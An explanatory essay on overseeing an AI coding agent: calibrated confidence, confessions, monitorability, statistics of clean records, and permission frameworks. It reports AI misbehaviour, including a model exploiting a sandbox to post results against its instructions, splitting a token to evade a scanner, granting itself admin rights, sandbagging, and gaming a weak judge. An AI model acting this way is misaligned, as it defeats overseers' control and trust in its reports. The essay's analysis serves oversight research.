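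The confidence figure was an average of the probabilities the model gave to the words it generated, not a number the model output as part of its answer. An earlier version prompted the model for a number, and it output 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest. An engineer who applied her 90% rule to that version would have approved all of those answers, right or wrong.

### Earlier work on forecasts that drive decisions

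Economists and computer scientists had already found that forecasts become less trustworthy when somebody acts on them. This can happen even if the forecaster has no stake in the decision. Suppose an expert believes that fix A has a 60% chance of working and fix B has a 10% chance. An engineer will try the fix with the better forecast and score the expert on that forecast alone, using the Brier rule, which penalizes inaccuracy. If the expert is honest, the engineer tries A, and the expert's average penalty is 0.24 because A's outcome is hard to predict. If the expert instead claims that A has a 5% chance, the engineer tries B and never tests the false claim about A. The expert is then scored only on the honest 10% forecast for B, for an average penalty of 0.09.

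As Lovén and colleagues summarise this literature, Othman and Sandholm established the conflict in 2010, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule guarantees truthful reports. Chen and colleagues found a solution in 2014. The decision maker chooses at random, with some chance for every option, and gives more weight to the scores of options that were unlikely to be chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that she must then sometimes pick an option she expects to be worse, and suggests asking instead for forecasts of something she can observe whatever she decides. For the billing code, this could be whether a proposed change passes a hidden set of tests.

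Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when a decision depends on an expert's reports, the expert can be induced to report honestly only about how good the recommended action is. The engineer could learn what to expect from the fix she adopts, but not how the alternatives compare with it.

In the trilemma, the agent wants the approval itself. Scoring every report can't remove that interest. Lovén and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues' repair isn't available because it adjusts payments that the decision maker controls. Their model also assumes that each report gets a score even if the overseer refuses the action. In practice, a refused change has an outcome only if somebody else carries it out. If the engineer drops refused changes, she can't score those reports, and the problem of the untested forecast returns.

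### Which agents this applies to

The result applies to an agent that reports a numerical confidence, gains from acting without approval, and also gets a score for accuracy. Whether real agents fit this description depends on how developers train them.

Training in a simulated workplace would meet the premise directly if the agent had to state its confidence, a low number blocked the action, and a blocked task earned no reward. The premise can also hold less obviously. Many developers train models on human preferences, using a second model that predicts which answers people will like. If the second model gives confident answers higher scores and the developer adds a Brier score to improve calibration, the two rewards conflict in the same way. Generating many answers and keeping the one that scores best can have a similar effect.

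Much ordinary training doesn't fit the premise. A model that reports no confidence has none to inflate. If developers train on preferences without an accuracy score to counter overconfidence, the model may become more overconfident than the formula predicts, though better data can help. Developers also often penalise a model for moving far from an earlier version. This limits the inflation if the earlier version was well calibrated, but the limit shifts whenever developers replace that version with a newer one.

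The engineer's rule doesn't train the model, since refusing a change leaves its weights as they were. The incentive would affect the model only if her decisions were used in later training, for instance if the vendor collected usage data and counted a session without interruptions as a success. Firms could create similar pressure by repeatedly replacing agents that ask for help with agents that don't. Both routes are inferences from the theory, and Lovén and colleagues tested neither. They also suspect that an agent might inflate within a single session if its instructions make the benefit clear, so the engineer has some reason to leave her 90% threshold out of the prompt.

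One recent case looks like the predicted pattern. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company decided not to release. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission. A reward for uninterrupted work could produce both faults, but so could many other things, and the interview gives no cause.

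### From numbers to written reasons

The trilemma doesn't cover reasons given in words, so applying it to the billing agent's log is an inference, and there are arguments for and against it.

A reader can't score an agent's stated reason the way she can score a forecast. If the agent gives a change a 90% chance of working and the change fails, the failure counts against that forecast. If the agent says it chose the refund code because a fault there would cost the most, no later event shows whether that was why. In the formula, the accuracy weight *w*_C would therefore be close to zero, leaving little to discourage the agent from writing a reason to win approval. Smyth and colleagues measured misleading reports when no autonomy was at stake, so their results don't show how much worse the problem might be when it is.

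On the other hand, training can shape only what a model can vary, and most models that OpenAI tested before GPT-6 Astra had little control over their chain of thought. Training can still shape the log, because log entries are output. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the same models followed instructions about their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

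### Deciding in advance, or asking somebody else

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. One is commitment, in which the overseer fixes in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and who handles the others. The engineer could let the agent merge changes to documentation and test files, and handle everything that touches payments herself. She loses some automation, but all the work still gets done if she is competent to do the rest.

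In their version of commitment, the agent still reports its confidence on permitted tasks and hands over any that fall below the threshold. They acknowledge that the payoff alone would tempt the agent to overstate its confidence, so they assume that some mechanism enforces honest reports. They don't say how this mechanism could work without knowing the true chance of success. The map is the more reliable part, because software can check which files a change touches without asking the agent.

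The other remedy is role separation. The agent proposes the change, and a separate critic, trained only for accurate forecasts, supplies the confidence. Since the critic gets no reward for approval, the ordinary Brier score is enough to make honest forecasts its best strategy. But the critic needs as much information about the change as the agent has, and small errors matter more than its score suggests. If it is typically off by 5 percentage points, the Brier penalty for that error is only 0.0025, yet a change with an 86% chance can easily pass as 90%. Lovén and colleagues tested neither remedy.

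*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to build a reporter that shares most of its weights with the agent. Developers train an honest persona in an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. They switch the adapter off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change how the agent behaves.

### Rewarding confessions only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of a related separation within a single model. A version of GPT-5 Thinking was trained to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The model lists the instructions and objectives that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward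 for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward its answer earned and get another for admitting that it cheated.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI defines it, this is the chance of both happening together, not the share of violations that went unconfessed. If the model misbehaved in 22% of its answers, for example, it left one violation in five unconfessed. OpenAI reports that most failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't recognised.

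A cheating model could presumably cheat on its confession too. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failed answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

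Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing how a model can earn reward for its answer and for its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating is then the better way to earn the reward for the answer. For the confession, the model could try to fool the judge again, with the same 50% chance, or it could point to the line where it cheated, which the judge can easily confirm. Confessing is the better choice if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time. The argument is strongest for deliberate cheating that leaves evidence, and it gives less reason to expect a true account of a motive.

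One of their results points to that weakness. They compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, and in most tests the model became more likely to admit bad behaviour instead of saying it was unsure. The apparent exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the cases counted as failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit, so an overseer would not have learned its motive from the confession.

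Confessions also don't replace the chain of thought. When a monitor had to detect the influence of a hint or a bias, it often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some tests a confession helped. A chain of thought may also show a problem that nobody thought to ask about when requesting the confession. But confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning. All of this evidence, including the follow-up, comes from OpenAI and has not been independently replicated.

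The method depends on training not penalizing the model for confessing, and using confessions to decide autonomy can break that condition. If the engineer withdraws merge rights after a confession and the vendor later trains the model on data that treats lost rights as failure, that training discourages future confessions. She can safely act on confessions only if her response doesn't affect the model's rewards.

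### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

The same concern applies to the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, automated graders often score an agent's work. Suppose a grader also read the billing agent's reasoning and lowered the reward whenever the text mentioned switching off a failing test. The agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the test on, or by switching it off without mentioning it. The second option keeps the benefit of the shortcut and removes the evidence a monitor would need.

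OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend tamper-proof storage for transcripts. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial, and they cover training, not deployment.

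Developers can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The review assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. That is somewhat reassuring about those training runs, but the accident shows that a customer can't infer from a developer's policy what happened in a particular run.

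The rule protects only the chain of thought. A reason that the billing agent writes in a log field is part of its output, so a grader that scores the output will probably see it. If the grader gives higher scores to explanations that sound sensible, training will favour them whether or not they are true. An engineer who wants reasons that training hasn't shaped to suit a reader would have to ask the vendor separately about the log field, or ask for access to the raw chain of thought.

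Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company measures monitorability both during training and before deployment. In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under this arrangement, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish a report on training incentives. It will assess claims including one that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

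## How far a clean record justifies wider permission

The engineer can learn from an honest account what the billing agent has done, but she is deciding about work it hasn't done yet. Suppose the agent has proposed 300 changes, she has reviewed each one before merging it, and nobody has found a fault. She has to work out what that record implies about how the agent would perform if it merged changes without her review.

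### How people widen permission today

Many people widen an agent's permission by changing a setting. In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experienced users were about twice as likely as new users to approve everything automatically in a given session, and that they also interrupted the agent more often. Users could change this setting regardless of the agent's record.

People who still approve an agent's actions one at a time rarely refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Nearly half of active command-line users have also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

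Most permission prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how well people notice harmful commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by less than a percentage point. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product.

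New Claude Code sessions on several plans now use this classifier by default. In the system Anthropic's engineers describe, tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without further checks. Users can add their own rules, and the classifier judges the remaining actions. Permission therefore depends on the kind of action rather than on how many clean tasks the agent has completed. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would probably include changes to the billing system.

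Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change.

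Yu and colleagues think habit explains it better than justified trust, but they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than they suggest, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. If habit is part of the explanation, the last 100 clean entries in the billing agent's record are weaker evidence than the first 100.

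### How OpenAI withdrew a model and restored it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company narrowed an agent's permission because of its record. The agent could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored use of it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured.

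In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. Their record was clean partly because they were less persistent, so it was a poor guide to how a more persistent successor would behave.

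In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself. The model had written, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, which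 may partly explain the low rating.

Limited internal access then resumed, and OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. This is moderately encouraging, but the replay used the kinds of failure that had shaped the safeguards, and OpenAI gives neither a catch rate nor a number of sessions. Without those two numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate how much evidence the clean weeks provide.

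### What 300 clean tasks show

The calculation is simple if review catches every failure. Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on a task, and assume that this chance stays the same and that the tasks are independent. The chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

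Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For the engineer's 300 changes, the limit is 1%. An agent with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 changes without a failure about one time in twenty. The billing agent's real rate may be much lower, but 300 changes are too few to establish that. If it merges 2,000 changes a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about 20 bad ones.

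A clean record must be impractically long to show that failures are very rare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. To show this from its record alone, an agent would need to complete about 300,000 tasks without a dangerous failure.

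Review doesn't catch everything, though. If it catches a share *s* of failures, the chance that a task produces a visible failure is *ps* instead of *p*. The same steps then give

*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*)

The table applies this to several catch rates, including the ones from Anthropic's experiment.

| Share of failures caught | Limit after 300 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
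| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 89% (Anthropic's classifier) | 1.1% | about 340 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
| 13.6% (testers overall) | 7.4% | about 2,200 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 20% | 6,000 |

Anthropic measured these rates on dangerous commands in permission prompts, and the engineer's own rate for billing faults could be quite different. If she doesn't know her rate, a clean record can't put an upper limit on how often the agent fails, because a reviewer who catches nothing would see a clean record even if the agent failed every time. The correction also applies when a model does the reviewing, because models miss failures too.

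She can estimate *s* by having a colleague plant known faults among the agent's changes. If she catches 20 of 40, her catch rate is about 50%, but with so few faults it could plausibly be as low as 34%. Using 34% instead of 50% raises the limit from 2% to 2.9%. The estimate assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the agent's own, and her colleague can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

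The number of tasks can also overstate the evidence. If the 300 changes were really 30 groups of ten nearly identical edits, the record is closer to 30 independent tasks, and the limit is closer to 10%. The engineer should keep any failure in the count rather than restart and wait for a clean run, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually complete 300 tasks in a row without failing. One failure in 300 tasks only raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

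### When a clean record is no evidence at all

The limit on the failure rate ignores whatever the engineer believed about the agent beforehand. Bayes' rule includes it. It multiplies her earlier odds that the agent is trustworthy by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(clean record | trustworthy) / P(clean record | untrustworthy)

A clean record therefore raises her confidence only to the extent that an untrustworthy agent would have been less likely to produce it.

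Suppose a trustworthy agent fails on 0.1% of changes and an untrustworthy one on 2%, and she starts with even odds that the agent is trustworthy. The table shows how 300 clean changes would shift those odds.

| Share of failures caught | Chance of a clean record if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Ratio | Resulting chance that the agent is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 0.2% | 318 | 99.7% |
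| 50% | 86% | 4.9% | 18 | 95% |
| 13.6% | 96% | 44% | 2.2 | 68% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Worse review makes a clean record more likely and less informative. In the last row the ratio is one, so the clean record doesn't change the engineer's initial estimate.

The ratio can also be one when review is perfect. An agent might work faultlessly while somebody checks every change, then cut corners once nobody does. Its supervised record would look the same as a trustworthy agent's, whether it covered 300 tasks or 300,000.

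This can happen even when the agent isn't acting strategically. An agent might propose excellent changes but handle conflicts badly when two people have edited the same file. If it has never been allowed to merge, it has never had to resolve such a conflict, so its record can't show the weakness. The 300 changes are good evidence against general carelessness, but to learn about either of these other faults, the engineer needs to observe the agent where a trustworthy agent and an untrustworthy one would behave differently.

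### Why the evidence may not transfer

The merge conflicts are an example of a general problem with new actions. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, express it by dividing an agent's decisions into those with enough precedents in the record and those without. If *B* is the share without enough precedents, then

overall success = (1 − *B*) × success with precedents + *B* × success without them

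If an eighth of the agent's decisions lack precedents and it gets 99% of the others right, its overall success rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. More evidence about familiar decisions wouldn't narrow that range much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unfamiliar ones.

Higher stakes matter even if the failure rate stays the same. While the engineer reviews every change, a fault she catches takes a few minutes of her time. Once she stops reviewing, the same fault could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount. A 1% limit on failures might be good enough for proposals but unacceptable for merges. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

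An agent's clean record may not apply after an update. If the vendor replaces the model, the 300 clean changes were made by the old one. New tools, a rewritten prompt or stored memories can also change how an agent behaves while its name and login stay the same. Even if the engineer has reasons to think the new version is more capable, it may not be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

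Some of their measures would help the engineer test whether a record transfers. One repeats each task several times and scores consistency as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, although a single attempt would probably succeed. Other measures rerun the tasks after harmless changes, such as renamed data fields or reworded instructions, and divide the new success rate by the old one. If the billing agent fell from 90% to 72%, it would score 0.8, and the engineer would know that its record depended partly on details she hadn't meant to test.

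### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently when something in its input shows that it is being tested. A model in OpenAI's work on confessions sandbagged in this way, although it had read what a high score would lead to and didn't have to infer it.

The effect on the engineer's limit is easy to calculate for the worst case. Suppose an agent recognises a share *q* of its tests and never fails on those. Only the remaining tests can reveal a failure, so the limit becomes

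*p* ≈ 3/(*ns*(1 − *q*))

After 300 clean test tasks, with checks that catch 50% of failures, an agent's failure rate in real use could be up to 2% if it recognises none of the tests, or up to 10% if it recognises 80% of them. If it recognises all of them, the clean record puts no upper limit on the failure rate, and the likelihood ratio is again one.

The value of *q* is hard to measure because the chain of thought may not mention that the agent has recognised a test, just as it may not mention a hint. An agent can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so a remark about being tested doesn't prove that its behaviour changed. A better experiment would adapt the hint tests by replacing the misleading hint with a cue about supervision.

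Ordinary supervised work has the same weakness. If the harness asks the engineer to approve each change and passes her answer to the model, the agent's input shows that somebody is checking. That cue disappears when she grants merge rights. She could test the agent without that cue by giving it a merge tool that behaves like the real one but sends changes to a copy of the billing system. Tests based on past changes to the firm's own code would be more realistic than invented ones.

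OpenAI accepts that even realistic tests will never match real use perfectly, so it pairs them with limited deployment, monitoring and the ability to withdraw access.

### Proposals that tie permission to evidence

Several researchers have proposed widening permission according to explicit rules instead of habit. Their proposals use different evidence and address different weaknesses in a clean record.

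Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test agents on cases with known answers, so the evaluation doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing each failure. They evaluate an agent together with an oversight policy, which is a rule for which results a person must check. They use one set of cases to choose the cheapest policy that reaches a target success rate, then test that policy unchanged on a separate set. Without the second set, a policy could look good only because it suited the cases used to select it.

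A test of this approach covered 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent must decide from a patient's record whether kidney injury followed a scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. An overseer comparing only accuracy would have missed this difference. The target is modest because it allows almost one failure in four even after human review.

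The agent also states its confidence in each verdict. If a policy uses this number to choose cases for review, the decision depends partly on self-report, and training that rewards autonomy could inflate the stated confidence. The qualification also covers only the kind of work the cases came from, so success at proposing billing changes wouldn't qualify an agent to merge them.

Pal and Bhattacharya's method uses no self-report. It counts what happened in a company's existing process, using logs of who did what and when. An agent would have to ask a person whenever a situation had too few precedents, the amount of money was too large, or past practice was too varied. They measure variety with Shannon entropy:

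*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of past cases in which action *a* came next. If two actions each came next half the time, *H* is 1 bit. If one came next 90% of the time and the other 10%, *H* is about 0.47 bits, and an agent could choose the more common action with more confidence.

One analysis covered 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. Describing each situation in more detail, including the value of the order and whether a person or a system was acting, increased the number of distinct situations from 42 to 668. At that level of detail, 1.7% of decisions had fewer than 50 precedents and 12.5% had fewer than 1,000. A large log can therefore contain little evidence about particular decisions. Errors also accumulate over a case. An agent that was right 95% of the time at each of six independent steps would complete about 74% of cases without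 a mistake.

The agent Pal and Bhattacharya tested was a simple program that chose the most common next action in older cases. They counted a choice as correct if it matched what happened in later cases, so a copied mistake would also count as correct. The frequency of the most common action predicted the program's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. This supports using logs to identify routine decisions, but it is little evidence of how a language model would perform, because a language model may not choose the routine action.

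*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses changes that occur after an agent is approved. Its design distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the current system. For example, a test report on last month's model may be valid but no longer applicable. When the model, its tools or its surroundings change, software determines which evidence still applies and reduces or restores the agent's authority, up to a limit that a person has set.

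Each version of the billing agent's authority has a number. Suppose the agent gets permission to merge a change under version 41, and the change waits in a queue. If the vendor then replaces the model and the agent's authority shrinks, the version number becomes 42. The merge software rejects the old permission and requires a new decision. With only a daily or weekly review, the change could merge under the old permission before the next review.

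Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in simulated trading. The tests show that the software can follow its rules in one setting, but they don't show that the rules grant the right amount of authority. The core rule doesn't require a self-report, so an organisation using the system would have to decide whether to count an agent's own account as evidence.

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) is the proposal closest to a record of good conduct. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards. Such drafts are works in progress and expire after six months. Under the proposal, software outside the agent signs a log of the agent's sessions and calculates five scores from 0 to 1. Each score has a recommended starting value of 0.5 and drifts back towards its starting value when the agent is inactive. High scores can lead to a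 recommendation for more authority, but a person must approve any increase.

The drift is sensible, because old evidence is less likely to apply to the current agent. Human approval is also a useful safeguard, though people may approve recommendations as readily as they approve prompts. The scores themselves are harder to defend:

- Self-assessment compares the agent's declared confidence with whether the policy software allowed its actions. An allowed action can still be a mistake, so this doesn't measure whether the agent is right as often as it claims.
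- Judgment depends on how people responded when the agent asked for help. As defined, it doesn't count the times the agent should have asked and didn't.
- Effectiveness is the share of sessions that the log records as having achieved their goal. Its value depends on who checked the goal.
- Precision falls when the agent reverses its own decisions. An agent that leaves a mistake in place would score better than one that corrects it.
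- Adaptability rises when the agent succeeds after the policy software has refused an action. The OpenAI model that disguised its login token did something similar when it retried and got past the scanner.

Sato argues that an agent can influence its scores only through its behaviour. That protects the log from forgery, but an agent can still behave in ways that raise its scores without doing better work. Under the draft's design, agents with high scores are also interrupted less often, so training on those outcomes could reward this behaviour. The draft specifies a system and includes a walk-through, but has no section reporting an experiment.

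| Proposal | Evidence | Role of self-report | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out qualification | Results on cases with known answers | Agent states its confidence in each verdict | 16 agent systems, 750 clinical audits |
| Event-log analysis | Counts of past decisions | None | Simple simulated agent on purchasing records |
| Continuous authorisation | Evidence that applies to the current system | Not required by the core rule | Scripted scenarios in simulated trading |
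| Progressive Trust | Signed log of the agent's sessions | Declared confidence, compared with policy decisions | No experiment |

### Widening permission in steps

The engineer can combine parts of these designs. She could let the agent merge only one kind of change, such as small edits to the refund code, and decide in advance which of those edits still need her approval. She could then test that rule on past changes whose results she knows, and on merges into a copy of the system. If the vendor replaced the model, she would repeat the tests before letting the new version merge anything.

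None of this limits the possible failure rate of an agent that recognises every test, so she would also have to watch the agent after granting the permission. But evidence accumulates more slowly once she stops reviewing everything. If she checks a random tenth of the merged changes and catches half of the faults in them, she catches 5% of all faults. After 300 merges with no fault found, the failure rate could still be as high as 20%, and she would need 6,000 such merges to lower that limit to 1%. Customer complaints would add some evidence, though possibly months late. She can learn faster by reviewing most merges in the first few weeks and fewer as merges with no fault found accumulate.

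## Failures that a complete and unaltered trail still misses

Suppose the billing agent's trail records every action accurately, and an outside anchor lets the engineer confirm that nobody has changed it. The agent can still do damage that she won't find by checking the entries one at a time, and some that she won't find even by reading them all.

### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

A reviewer who checks log entries one at a time can miss a leak of customer data. For example, an agent reads customers' payment details in the morning to trace a fault in the refund code. In the afternoon, it emails a sample file to the billing software supplier and asks for help. Both entries pass inspection because the agent has permission to read the details and to email the supplier. Together, they show a possible leak, since the sample file may contain some of those payment details.

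Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe rules that can catch this. They define a rule *j* as a function of four inputs:

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- *A* is the agent's identity, with details such as its registered purpose.
- *P*ᵢ is its path so far, meaning every step with its input and output.
- *s*\* is the action it proposes to take next, whose result nobody knows yet.
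- Σ is a shared store of facts about all the organisation's agents.

The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result so that an auditor can recalculate it.

Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, while the rule against leaks also uses the agent's earlier actions. Each data source has a sensitivity rating. The score for an action that sends data outside is the highest rating among the sources the agent has already accessed, divided by the maximum possible rating. The table assumes that payment details rate 4 out of 5.

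| Action | Access control | Leak rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read payment details | 0 | 0 |
| Email the supplier afterwards | 0 | 0.8 |
| Email the supplier without having read anything sensitive | 0 | 0 |

Some violations involve two agents. A bank may have one agent that works with details of pending deals and another that works with the traders, with an information barrier between them. If the first delegates a task to the second, restricted information can cross the barrier even though each agent stays within its own permissions. Neither agent's trail contains the whole violation, so the function needs Σ.

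More detailed logging wouldn't have stopped the email to the supplier, because both facts were already in the log. Somebody has to write the rule that connects them, and software has to apply it before the agent sends the email. If the software applies the rule only to the finished log, it finds the leak after the data has gone.

Kaptein and colleagues work for Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind, and they report no experiments. Their example rules are also crude. The leak rule doesn't take into account what the email contains, so a meeting invitation sent after the agent had read payment details would also score 0.8. Another rule blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. As written, one approval for a harmless email would allow every later email in the same task.

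Combining rules causes a further problem. The overall score is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If 20 rules each return 0.05, *v* is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and the software may block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The formula treats the rules as independent, although the same fact may trigger several of them. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules without enforcement to see what they would block. They concede that Kyvvu's current scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not calibrated probabilities.

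### Risks that never occurred to the agent

Suppose the agent fixes a rounding error in a function that calculates refunds. The tests pass, and the reason the agent logged for the change is sensible and true. But the firm's tax report uses the same function, and its totals are now wrong. The agent never thought about the tax report, so the report doesn't appear in even a complete log of its reasoning.

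The engineer could require the agent to list the risks of every edit before making it. Writing the list might lead the agent to look for risks it would otherwise have missed, but the list can contain only risks the agent thinks of. If the tax report isn't on it, she can't tell whether the agent overlooked the report or considered it and dismissed the risk without recording it. Telling the agent to check the tax report would work, but only if she had already thought of that risk herself.

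She needs ideas from somewhere other than the agent. An ordinary programming tool can list every part of the code that calls the changed function. She can also run last year's invoices through the old and new versions and compare everything the system produces, including reports that nobody expected to change.

A colleague could also list the risks without seeing the agent's list. The overlap between the two lists then gives a rough estimate of how many risks neither contains, by a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

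*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If the agent lists 8 risks, the colleague lists 10 and they share 4, the estimated total is 20. The two lists contain 14 different risks, so about 6 are probably missing from both, though the method can't identify them. It assumes that the lists are independent and that every risk is equally easy to think of. In practice, obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. A second copy of the same model would be a particularly poor choice of colleague because it would tend to think of the same risks.

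### Following a wrong rule correctly

The engineer tells the agent to refund any customer charged twice on the same day. She has forgotten that some customers hold two accounts and pay for both on the first of the month. The agent refunds 200 of them, and for each one it logs the two charges and cites the rule.

An auditor who checked whether every refund met the policy would have to conclude that it did. The fault is that the policy doesn't match what the firm wanted, and the trail doesn't record what the firm wanted. More detail about each refund would only add evidence of compliance.

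The same thing can happen in training, where a check on the result replaces the rule. OpenAI found an example when it reviewed the training of a model involved in a security incident in July 2026. An agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website. The website's interface had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time there. The agent's actions were available for inspection, but the reward depended on the result, so training rewarded the agent for meeting the stated requirement. The review also found that probing of this kind became more common during one of the model's training runs.

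To find a wrong rule, the engineer needs evidence about its effects. Complaints would be poor evidence here, because customers who receive money they aren't owed may keep quiet. The engineer might find the mistake by comparing refunds with bank records, or by having somebody who knows the customers review the first ten refunds. If the rule had wrongly charged people, complaints would be much more useful, provided the customers had a way to make them. Shi and DiFranzo found a clearly described way to challenge an agent's action in only 1 of their 63 public papers and documents, and a clear account of recovery in 2.

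A good log is still useful once somebody has found the mistake. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording which version of each rule was in force at every step. With that record, the engineer could find all 200 refunds and decide what to do about them.

### Two agents with the same trail

Suppose two agents have each made the same 300 clean changes, one aiming to keep the billing correct and the other to get its changes approved. Their explanations also match, so the likelihood ratio is one and the trail can't help the engineer tell them apart.

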